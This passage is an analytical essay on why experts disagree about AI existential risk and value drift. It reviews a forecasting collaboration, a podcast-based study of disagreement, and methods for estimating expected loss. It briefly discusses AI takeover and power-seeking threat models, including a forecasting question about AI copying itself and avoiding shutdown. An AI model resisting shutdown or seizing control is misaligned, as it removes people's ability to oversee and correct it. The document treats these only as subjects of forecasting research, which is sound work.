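Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The team recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. They were recruited mainly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and from people in effective altruism,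 a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

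The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A rich, populous civilisation with worthless values would not count.

The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Little of this small movement was due to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one. That change lowers the study's figure but might not lower an estimate of lost value, since a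 takeover that leaves people alive could still leave AI with the wrong values in control of everything.

### How to score a crux

Participants spent much of their time looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the answer to a larger question. They and the organisers proposed about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030.

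If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and would still say 3% after a major cyberattack, she must also say 3% if no attack happens. Learning whether an attack happened would then not change her forecast, however frightening the attack would be. In the study, a question on cyberattacks was nearly worthless for this reason. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 21% with or without them.

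Now suppose that some other event has a 15% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 10%. Her present estimate has to be the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If *p* is her estimate now, *c* the chance of the event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ her estimates if it does or doesn't happen, then:

*p* = *c* *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) *p*₀

With her numbers, *p*₀ comes to about 1.8%. If the event fails to happen, she has to become less worried.

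Rosenberg and colleagues score such a question by how much uncertainty it should remove:

value of information = *H*(*p*) − *c* *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *c*) *H*(*p*₀)

Here *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when someone is certain and largest when they are at 50%. They chose a logarithmic score because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They then divide the result by *H*(*p*), which is what the woman would expect to gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. Her second question scores about 8% of the maximum. That would have been an excellent score in the study, where the concerned group's best question with an answer by 2030 had a median of 2.4%.

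### What the cruxes explained

The table gives median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, depending on how some of the questions turn out. Because each figure is a separate median, a row may not match any one person's views.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
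| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 28% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants may have been deferring to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. The groups' top five questions otherwise had nothing in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology that could kill everybody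 and whether AI would really seek power. Answering one group's questions would therefore do little to persuade the other.

The METR question was the best at bringing the two sides together. The report gives the example of Blake, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. Yael thinks a "yes" is 31.5% likely, and would move to 30.5% on a "yes" and 19.4% on a "no". Blake thinks a "yes" is 15% likely and would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap between them, now 22.7 points, would therefore widen to about 30 on a "yes" and narrow to about 19 on a "no". On the study's measure, the question should close 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 points. Averaging the two possible gaps, using a 22% chance of "yes" that combines their odds, gives a fall of about one point.

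All of that narrowing comes from their disagreement about how likely a "yes" is. By Yael's own odds, her estimate will on average stay where it is, as any consistent forecaster's must. We should expect her estimate to fall, to about 21%, only if Blake's odds are right. If two consistent people agree on the odds of an event, they can't expect its outcome to shrink the gap between their estimates in percentage points, so a useful crux has to be a question on which they already give different odds.

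So it isn't surprising that no single question was very informative. Even when each participant could pick the question most informative for them, the median score was only 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect their views to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, or her current estimate would have to be higher. But participants never said how they would react if several surprising things happened together, so the study may understate how much a run of bad news could change their estimates.

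The same scoring applies to questions about drift. The answer to the question about AI systems owning property would move someone from 40% to either 50% or about 37%, which scores about 1% of the maximum. The question is probably still worth asking, but it is unlikely to settle much.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms:

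| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
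| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics', but its estimate for severe harm over a thousand years was only a third higher. The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The sceptics mostly seem to expect the danger later. If a risk totals 30% over a thousand years and is the same every year, about 2.7% of it falls before 2100. This is far above the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% for that period. The gap is partly because the longer question covers more kinds of harm, but their date of 2450 suggests they also expect the risk to rise over time.

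This result bears most directly on value drift. For someone interested in the next million years, it hardly matters whether AI takes over the direction of society in 2045 or 2450. Both medians support the claim that something other than present human values could end up in control, at least if the AI systems don't simply act on those values. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about how fast change will happen, but value drift could do damage even if it is slow.

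However, two groups that agree on 30% or 40% here could still disagree completely about how much of the future's value is likely to be lost. The thousand-year question covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and human wellbeing below 4 out of 10. A society of contented people would not count, even if they had terrible values or neglected vast numbers of digital minds. The harm also didn't have to last, so a dreadful century followed by recovery would count. And some participants may not have thought it bad for AI to displace humans as the main force.

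### Reasons taken from podcast interviews

The collaboration relied on a few people willing to give up their evenings. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for the sources of disagreement in what people had already said publicly on Lex Fridman's technology podcast.

A version from December 2025 used 463 transcripts. Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI and broke it into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its premises. Two models usually did each task separately, and a third compared and combined their work. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also added unstated premises that the speaker's argument needed.

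The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that AI won't easily manipulate people because everyone will have an AI assistant that screens out manipulation, much as a spam filter screens out spam. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, says that keeping it safe forever would mean writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

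The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one and had the models find the *root* of the disagreement, meaning the conflict that didn't depend on any earlier one. In 1,072 disagreeing pairs, the roots were:

| Type of premise | Share of roots | Share expected from how common the premises were |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
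| Current fact | 19% | 38% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Value judgement | 1% | 15% |

These shares are less precise than they look. The 1,072 pairs come from only 69 conclusions, each of which appears many times, so one unusual guest could affect dozens of pairs. The labels are also unstable. The 2025 version traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to whether anyone can control advanced AI, and the models classified this as a dispute about current facts. In a revised version from September 2026, the same two interviews yield disputes about forecasts and causes. The broader result, that the two sides rarely clash over values when they discuss extinction, is easier to believe because few podcast guests argue that extinction would be acceptable.

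Values matter more on other topics. The revised version adds AI's effect on human relationships, and Koçak and colleagues found that definitions and value judgements played a distinctly larger part there. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, points to evidence that such companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but he doubts that feeling less lonely because of an artificial partner is the benefit people were trying to measure. On jobs, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many, but disagree about whether the economy will adjust by itself and whether the change would be worth the disruption.

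Arguments about value drift are probably more like the one between Kuyda and Huberman than the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy, because people can agree on the facts about a society whose values have drifted and still disagree about how good it is.

### Which explanations hold up

The collaboration is evidence against the simplest explanation for disagreement, that one side lacks information. After dozens of hours of reading and argument, participants could mostly state their opponents' best points, but they still disagreed. In the interviews, too, premises about current facts were the root of the disagreement only half as often as their share of all premises would suggest.

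However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed a gap in the two sides' understanding of each other. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The concerned group's first argument was that *survival* requires many things to go right, but the sceptics left this out of their account of the other side's beliefs. The omission matters because a side has a much easier case if it can treat the outcome it argues for as the default. The debate over drift has the same structure. On a fussy view, a near-best future needs many things to go right, while on an easygoing view, a poor future needs many things to go wrong.

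Different assumptions about how fast the world changes fit the evidence better. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that big changes usually take a long time, while the concerned group started from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals after humans arrived. The two groups gave almost the same chance of very capable AI by 2100, yet their dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart, so they must disagree about what happens after such systems exist. This evidence only describes how people argued, because nobody tested whether changing someone's starting assumption would change their final estimate.

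The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics mostly wanted to see real AI systems do something dangerous. The sceptics have some reason to be wary, because an argument that needs eight independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 43% chance of being right, and people who build such arguments often forget a step. But the conclusion can still be true for reasons nobody has listed.

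Readers of the summary disagreed about how to interpret this difference. One pointed out that it shows a general outlook only if the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, it may be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent doesn't support the prediction. A third replied that this doesn't make the theory more likely to be true, and that its failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that something is wrong with it. That argument would be more convincing if those records included forecasts more than a year or two ahead.

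*Why They Disagree* can't show how often people disagree about what counts as good evidence, because none of its five types of premise is a standard of evidence. If a guest rejects a conclusion because the argument for it is too long or too speculative, the models have to classify the objection as something else.

If distrust of long arguments does explain much of the gap, people should disagree even more about drift, where nearly all of the case for a large loss is theoretical. The AI sceptics knew what would change their minds, but it is hard to think of an event by 2030 that would show anyone what values will be like in ten thousand years.

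Neither study tested whether people disagree because they judge the future by different standards. The collaboration asked mainly about extinction and collapse, which both groups presumably thought were bad, so different standards would have had little effect on their answers. In disagreements about value drift, different standards could explain most of the gap. If two people differ *only* in their standards, they will give the same odds for every event, so neither resolving a crux nor better forecasting can be expected to bring them together.

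The studies also leave open how much people's views depend on what drew them to their field. People who already find AI frightening are more likely to become AI safety researchers, and people who like base rates are more likely to become superforecasters. The collaboration couldn't measure this effect because it chose participants partly for the estimates they had given or seemed likely to give. The organisers noticed that the sceptics answered emails more readily and met more deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but these observations are anecdotal, with only 11 people on each side. Researchers could test the effect properly by surveying students before they choose a subject and again after several years in it. If the future AI safety researchers were already worried at the start, their expertise would explain less of their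 view than it seems to. They could still be right, since people may enter a field because they noticed a problem early.

### What could narrow the gap

Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers at the end of 2030, which will show which group better predicted AI over seven years. The Forecasting Research Institute admits it doesn't know how far anyone should then trust the winners about 2100. Trusting them about value drift would require extrapolating further. But if a group's case for drift depends on very rapid change, badly misjudging the pace of change for seven years would be a reason to give its predictions less weight.

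Early indicators are most useful when the two sides make different predictions about them. For drift, organisers could ask people on each side for the odds of each of a hundred events in the next ten years and keep the few on which the sides differ most. They should drop any event that would leave everyone's estimate of the loss unchanged, even if it is widely discussed. In the AI study, this rule would have eliminated several popular topics, including economic growth and laws that require testing before release.

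Conditional forecasts need careful wording. Someone who says she would be *more* worried about AI after governments regulated it might think the rules would backfire, or she might think they would help but that governments would pass them only after something alarming had happened. The study's wording allowed both readings, and Rosenberg and colleagues believe most people chose the second. A question about drift has the same problem, because a treaty to protect human values might reduce the danger, but its existence would suggest that the danger had already become obvious.

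The study also asked people what they would estimate if the answer to a crux was "yes", but calculated their estimates for "no" instead of asking for them. Future projects could ask for both and have people explain any inconsistency. They could also ask about combinations of events, since ten pieces of weak evidence may add up to a lot if they are largely independent, but to very little if they all have the same cause.

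The institute suggests that later collaborations might do better with smaller groups of people who work well together, research staff, in-person meetings and a longer schedule. This seems worth trying, although the results so far aren't encouraging. The sceptics spent the equivalent of about two weeks of full-time work on the project, and the median moved by 0.02 percentage points. More of the same kind of conversation would probably have a similar effect. Research staff might help more, because they could look up the answer when an argument depended on a question of fact.

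A collaboration on drift should also have participants forecast by each other's standards, which the AI project didn't need to do. Suppose Ann, who is fussy, values the expected future at 0.05, and Ben, who is easygoing, values it at 0.60. Each writes down in detail what makes a future good, and they swap. If Ann gives 0.55 using Ben's standard and Ben gives 0.06 using Ann's, they expect nearly the same future but disagree about what it is worth, so they can argue about ethics instead of the pace of AI. If Ann gives 0.10 even by Ben's standard, she expects a much worse future than he does, and they should look for a crux.

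## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Once two people have stated their moral standards, they can each combine their views on change, control, persistence and loss into a single estimate and see which of the four they disagree about most. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured any of them.

### Multiplying the four claims

Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.6 chance that many future agents will come to hold values far from her standard. If they do, she gives a 0.5 chance that those values will control most resources, and if that happens too, a 0.5 chance that nothing will ever correct them. In that case, she expects the future to lose 0.7 of what it would have been worth without the drift. Then:

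expected loss = *P*(change) × *P*(control, given change) × *P*(persistence, given both) × loss

= 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105

She thinks there is a 15% chance that drift will reduce the future's value by 70% and an 85% chance that it won't reduce it at all. Her expected loss is therefore 10.5%, though she doesn't think the actual loss will be about a tenth. A careless reader could report her view as 10.5%, 15% or 70%. The 10.5% is a share of what the future would be worth without drift. If a future without drift is worth 0.15 on the scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1), her expected loss on that scale is only about 0.016.

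Here is her estimate beside a higher and a lower one:

| | Change | Control | Persistence | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Low | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| High divided by low | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 | 912 |
| Share of the gap | 16% | 20% | 31% | 33% | 100% |

The high estimate is about 900 times the low one, although no single input differs by as much as a factor of ten. The last row shows each input's share of this gap, calculated with logarithms so that the shares add up. For example, the share for change is log 3 / log 912, or 16%.

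An ordinary scale would not give stable shares, because the effect of changing one input depends on the others. If the high estimator accepted the low figure for loss, her estimate would fall from 0.55 to 0.058. If the low estimator accepted the high figure, his would rise from 0.0006 to 0.0057. The first change is about a hundred times as large as the second, but both change the estimate by a factor of 9.5.

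These percentages describe two invented people. If both had put the loss at 0.95, persistence would account for 46% of the gap between them. Researchers could do the same calculation with real people's answers if they asked for the four inputs separately.

Better forecasting could shrink the shares for control and persistence, but part of the share for loss may be moral, and forecasting would not shrink that part. If the gap between the two people's figures for loss, 0.1 and 0.95, is entirely moral, and they agree on 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 for the other figures, their estimates will still be 0.015 and 0.14. Moral disagreement can also affect the figure for change, since people with different standards will disagree about which values are far from the right ones.

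### How the multiplication can go wrong

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power has six premises, and he states each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Thorstad (2026) restates them without that condition in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The omission doesn't matter there because he doesn't assign the premises probabilities, but anyone who did so and multiplied the results could get a badly wrong answer.

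For example, control and persistence may have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems with drifted values will run the world's governments and armies. If they do, control and persistence each have a probability of 0.9, and if they don't, each has a probability of 0.1. The average probability of each is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the chance that both happen is (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.41, which would raise the middle estimate from 0.105 to 0.17.

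One step can also make another less likely, since fast change may prevent any one set of values from lasting. If 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 were unconditional probabilities, the chance of all three steps happening could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the expected loss anything from 0 to 0.35.

A product also leaves out every other route to the same loss. A faction with drifted values might control few resources but destroy a great deal by carrying out threats. A society might hold terrible values for only a century but in that time start a war that nobody survives. Assadi accounts for this by calling his product a lower bound.

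Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one necessary step lowers the risk AI poses through that route, but we know little about the total risk until somebody has checked the other routes and any weaknesses they share. They also object to multiplying the same list of factors for every kind of catastrophe, because a factor that matters on one route may not matter on another. It would be better to estimate the routes separately and add them without counting any future twice. In the middle estimate, at least one of change, control and persistence has a 0.85 chance of failing. If other routes cause an average loss of 0.04 in those futures, the total rises from 0.105 to 0.139.

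Ignoring gains can cause a much larger error. The product can never be negative, so anyone who uses it alone assumes that drift can't help. But people may drift towards better values, as most people think they did when they turned against slavery. A loss can't exceed the whole value of the future unless the result is worse than extinction, but a gain can be several times that value if the future would otherwise have been poor. Suppose the future would be worth 0.15 without drift, and there is a 10% chance that drift raises it to 0.60. That is a gain of three times the original value, and multiplying by the 10% chance gives an expected gain of 0.3. Subtracting the middle estimate's loss of 0.105 leaves a net gain of 0.195.

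Someone who gives a single value for each input may also pick a typical value when she needs the average. Suppose she considers three theories of persistence equally plausible, and they imply probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9. If she uses the middle one and keeps the other inputs at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, her expected loss is 0.021. If she uses the average, which is about 0.34, it is 0.071. Even then, readers should see the range, because the expected loss is 0.002 under the first theory and 0.19 under the third.

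The last error occurs when people pick the highest of many uncertain estimates. Suppose the true expected loss is 0.05, and 20 people estimate it independently. Their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a typical error multiplies or divides the answer by three. The highest of the 20 estimates will typically be about eight times too high, or roughly 0.39, even though none of the 20 is biased. The same thing happens when one writer considers 20 ways values might drift and writes a book about the one that looks worst.

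The usual remedy is to move a noisy estimate back towards what one believed before seeing it. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, describes a version of this that draws on work by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. He applies it to forecasts of how much good an action will do. If someone starts by expecting no effect and then sees a forecast *s*, her new expectation should be *Ds*, where:

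*D* = 1 / (1 + σ²(noise) / σ²(prior))

Here σ²(noise) is the variance of the forecast's error, and σ²(prior) is the variance of the effects she thought possible beforehand. If the noise has three times the variance of the prior, *D* is 1/4, and a forecast loss of 0.4 becomes 0.1 if she started by expecting no loss. If she started by expecting a loss of 0.05, she should move a quarter of the way from 0.05 to 0.4, which gives about 0.14. This corrects only for ordinary noise, so if the forecast is also the highest of 20, she needs to allow for that too.

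### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A calculation can avoid all these errors and still rest on a bad theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give its probability *if their argument is sound*. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The probability people need is:

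*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If the report is flawed, she puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. Her overall estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, the report would almost certainly turn out to have been flawed.

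Ord and his co-authors divide possible mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, so the yield was fifteen megatons instead of the four to eight they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

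Small chances of error add up over a long argument. One analysis of a particle collider put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues note that the argument took about 30 steps. Even a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument is wrong somewhere, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

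When an estimated probability is tiny, a small doubt about the argument behind it can change the estimate enormously. If the estimate starts at 10%, the same doubt may move it only to 10.001%. Doubts about the case for value drift are much larger, though, so they matter even for moderate estimates. These doubts are usually about theory rather than arithmetic. Anyone can check the mean of five random factors, but it is contested whether a future's value behaves like a product of five factors.

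The same formula works for expected losses. Suppose an argument implies an expected loss of 0.5 but is only 30% likely to be sound, and someone expects a loss of 0.05 if it isn't. Then her overall figure is:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

The 0.05 can't come from the argument itself, because it describes what to expect if the argument fails. It has to come from everything else the person believes, such as historical evidence, other arguments and her general view of how societies change. Ord and colleagues say this is the hardest term to estimate, and it matters a lot here because it has a weight of 70%:

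| Expected loss if the argument fails | Overall expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.185 |
| 0 | 0.15 |
| −0.20 (an expected gain) | 0.01 |

It is a mistake to assume zero loss just because the argument has failed, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But 0.05 is no more neutral than zero. Someone who thinks drift has usually been moral progress might reasonably choose a negative number, which could cancel nearly all the loss that the argument supports.

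She should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. If she gave persistence a probability of 0.5 because she doubts that lock-in is possible, she has already allowed for that doubt. The 30% should cover only what she left out, such as the chance that the four claims are a poor way to think about the problem.

A second argument helps if it wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that used several arguments about microscopic black holes. The main argument was that any black hole would quickly decay. The second was that, even if a black hole were stable, it could probably lose its electric charge only in ways that current physics makes unlikely. The third, in case that was wrong too, was that the survival of very dense stars shows that black holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

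Suppose there were two such arguments for a loss of 0.5, each 30% likely to be sound and independent of the other. At least one would be sound with probability 0.51, and the overall figure would rise from 0.185 to 0.28. If they always failed together, the figure would stay at 0.185. Many arguments for large losses share the assumption that value grows in proportion to resources, so several of them give less support than the same number of independent arguments would.

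### Who has to prove what

People who disagree about the figure to use when an argument fails often disagree about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks a strong claim about AI risk needs a correspondingly strong argument. He examines the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and argues that its defenders mostly support weaker claims. Power is useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that an agent will seek it whatever the consequences. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

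He also objects to inferring what an agent will do by counting the goals it could have had. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't make him lucky to have the values he has, because his upbringing and moral learning made the decent ones far more likely. Listing more crimes he could commit wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

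This is a good objection to the quick argument that most possible values are terrible, so values that keep changing will probably become terrible. How likely a society is to reach terrible values depends on how values change and what pulls them in one direction or another, not just on how many terrible values there are. But the objection is weaker against Assadi and Carlsmith, who propose competition as the mechanism.

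In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wants claims of danger to rest on observed mechanisms. He argues that nobody had seen machines rapidly improve themselves in the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good suggested they might, and that this should make people more sceptical of an AI catastrophe in the near future. He calls the danger a "speculative hypothesis". His survey of AI stops in November 2025 and is partly out of date, but the same form of argument could apply to lock-in, which nobody has observed either.

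A lack of evidence counts against a theory more strongly the more likely the theory made it that we would have seen evidence by now. Suppose we give a theory of permanent lock-in a 30% chance of being right. If the theory implied a 90% chance of clear signs by today, and there are none, our estimate should fall to about 4%. If it implied only a 5% chance, because the technology doesn't exist yet, our estimate should fall only to about 29%. Most theories of lock-in are like the second case, so the lack of examples is weak evidence against them.

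Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument for each step on a route to catastrophe, since evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. They decline to give a probability of their own. In discussing gradual loss of control to AI, they stress that handing over decisions isn't enough, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems. An estimate of drift should likewise give separate evidence for control and for persistence.

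Assadi admits that nearly all the specific material in his paper is very speculative, and that people who predicted imminent disaster from population growth, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich, were badly wrong. But he argues that it is no less speculative to think that humanity will choose its future, because people would need to control competition and know a great deal about the long-run effects of their choices. He concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

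Assadi is right that we can't assume a good outcome without an argument. Someone who gives a large loss a 1% chance has to give its absence a 99% chance, and she needs a reason for being so confident. However, 50% isn't a sensible starting point, because anyone can describe a hundred incompatible disasters, and they can't all be 50% likely.

The best starting point is usually a record of similar cases, if there is one. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that surprisingly few events have large effects that last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and about half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in population or poverty between the most and least damaged areas. These cases support a low initial probability that any one change will persist. They are weaker evidence about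 a regime that locked in its values, because it would deliberately prevent recovery.

Some long-run estimates meet a high standard of evidence. Thorstad's example is an American programme to track asteroids, which found about 95% of the nearby ones more than a kilometre across for $70 million. Astronomers can calculate orbits far ahead and study earlier impacts, and extinction would obviously be permanent. Nobody has comparable evidence about future values. That is a reason for wide error bars, but it doesn't show that the estimate should be centred on zero.

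A strict burden of proof makes more sense for actions than for beliefs. Two people could assign the same probability to a large loss from value drift, yet one wants a world government to stop the drift and the other wants to fund a few historians. The first should have much better evidence, because a world government could do terrible damage if she is wrong.

### Whether any number is justified

Some people think the evidence is too poor to support any estimate. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, discusses what follows if nobody can predict how good the distant future will be. The strong version of this idea is that people know nothing about the future's value over thousands of years or more, while the weak version is that they know so little that they should adjust their decisions to allow for their ignorance.

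The case for the strong version relies partly on the poor record of long forecasts and partly on an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on new knowledge, and anyone who could predict that knowledge would already have it.

The paper argues that people who know nothing about the future's value should consider a good future as likely as an equally bad one. The good and bad possibilities cancel, so the future's expected value is zero. If it is zero both with and without drift, the expected loss from drift is also zero, and the *share* of value lost is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

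But this conclusion holds only if good and bad outcomes balance exactly. If a future of a given size has a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is 2% of the value of the good version, which could still be enormous. People generally try to make things better for themselves and those they care about, and that alone might make good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Popper's argument doesn't establish an exact balance, because people who can't predict a discovery can still have some idea of how it will be used.

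An expected loss of zero is as precise an estimate as 0.105 and needs as much support. Someone who thinks no precise number is justified should instead give a range, such as 0.0006 to 0.55, without saying which figure in it is most likely.

One reply is that people can't avoid numbers, because their choices imply them. Suppose a policy would prevent all loss from drift but reduce the future's value by 5%, perhaps by stopping people from improving their values. Supporting it makes sense only if the expected loss from drift is above 5%. Anyone who supports or opposes the policy is therefore implicitly judging whether the loss is that large, even if they never write down a probability.

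But she only needs to know whether the loss is above or below 0.05. If the policy cost 0.0001, it would be worth supporting for any loss from 0.0006 to 0.55. At a cost of 0.05, it is worth supporting in only part of that range, so she needs some other rule or better evidence. Thorstad notes that risk analysts who work on very long-term problems increasingly list possible dangers and plan for them without estimating how likely they are. This is sensible when one plan works well against most of the dangers, but a government can't use it to decide how much money to take from hospitals to pay for the plan.

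Another reply is that a number can be unreasonable even if nobody can prove it wrong. Few people would defend a 99.999% chance that future values will be the same as today's, given how much values have changed in the last century. The evidence can rule out extreme inputs even if it is too weak to favor 0.3 over 0.6. The weak version of cluelessness is therefore much easier to accept than the strong one, and it supports giving wide ranges rather than no estimate.

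### Testing a published estimate

Readers can check an estimate of loss from drift by asking these questions:

| Question | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| What moral standard does the estimate use, and what future does it compare with the drifted one? | Mistaking a moral disagreement for a factual one |
| Does each probability assume that the earlier steps have happened? | Treating linked steps as independent |
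| How else could the same loss come about? | Leaving out other routes |
| How likely is drift to improve the future, and by how much? | Ignoring gains |
| How much does the answer change across the plausible range of each input? | Using single values for wide ranges |
| How many other estimates were there, and why did this one get attention? | Selecting the highest |
| What loss should we expect if the main argument fails, and what supports that figure? | Treating the argument as certain, or assuming a default without evidence |

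One estimate, probably by Ryan Greenblatt, is that about 20% of the future's value would be lost if nobody restrained "locust-like" competitors. Its main input is an 80% chance that conflict in space favours the defender.

The estimate has no stated moral standard, counts a locust future as worthless, assumes that locusts will appear, and leaves out vacuum decay, which could destroy everything. The chance that locusts appear should be conditional on attackers having the advantage. This would probably raise it, because aggression would then be rewarded. The comparison also leaves out a possible benefit of having no restraints, since a government strong enough to stop locusts might also suppress good values.

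The single figure of 80% is less of a problem. The expected loss is proportional to the chance that attackers have the advantage, so only the average matters. Still, a range of 60% to 95% for defence would mean a loss of between 5% and 40%. Selection is probably not a problem either, because the commenter was disputing a more pessimistic view.

Filling the gaps with illustrative numbers shows how much the gaps matter. Suppose that if attackers have the advantage, there is a 50% chance that locusts take over, and that a future they control loses 80% of its value. The expected loss from locusts is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. If there is a 40% chance that vacuum decay is possible, and a 10% chance that someone triggers it if it is possible, that adds about 0.04, for a total of about 0.12.

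The 80% already allows for doubt about whether defence has the advantage. It doesn't cover the possibility that military strength doesn't decide who controls the stars, perhaps because persuasion or sabotage matters more. If there is a 50% chance that the assumption about military strength is wrong, and the expected loss in that case is 0.3, the overall expected loss is 0.21. That is almost exactly the original estimate, but only by coincidence. If the expected loss in that case were 0.05, the overall figure would be 0.085.
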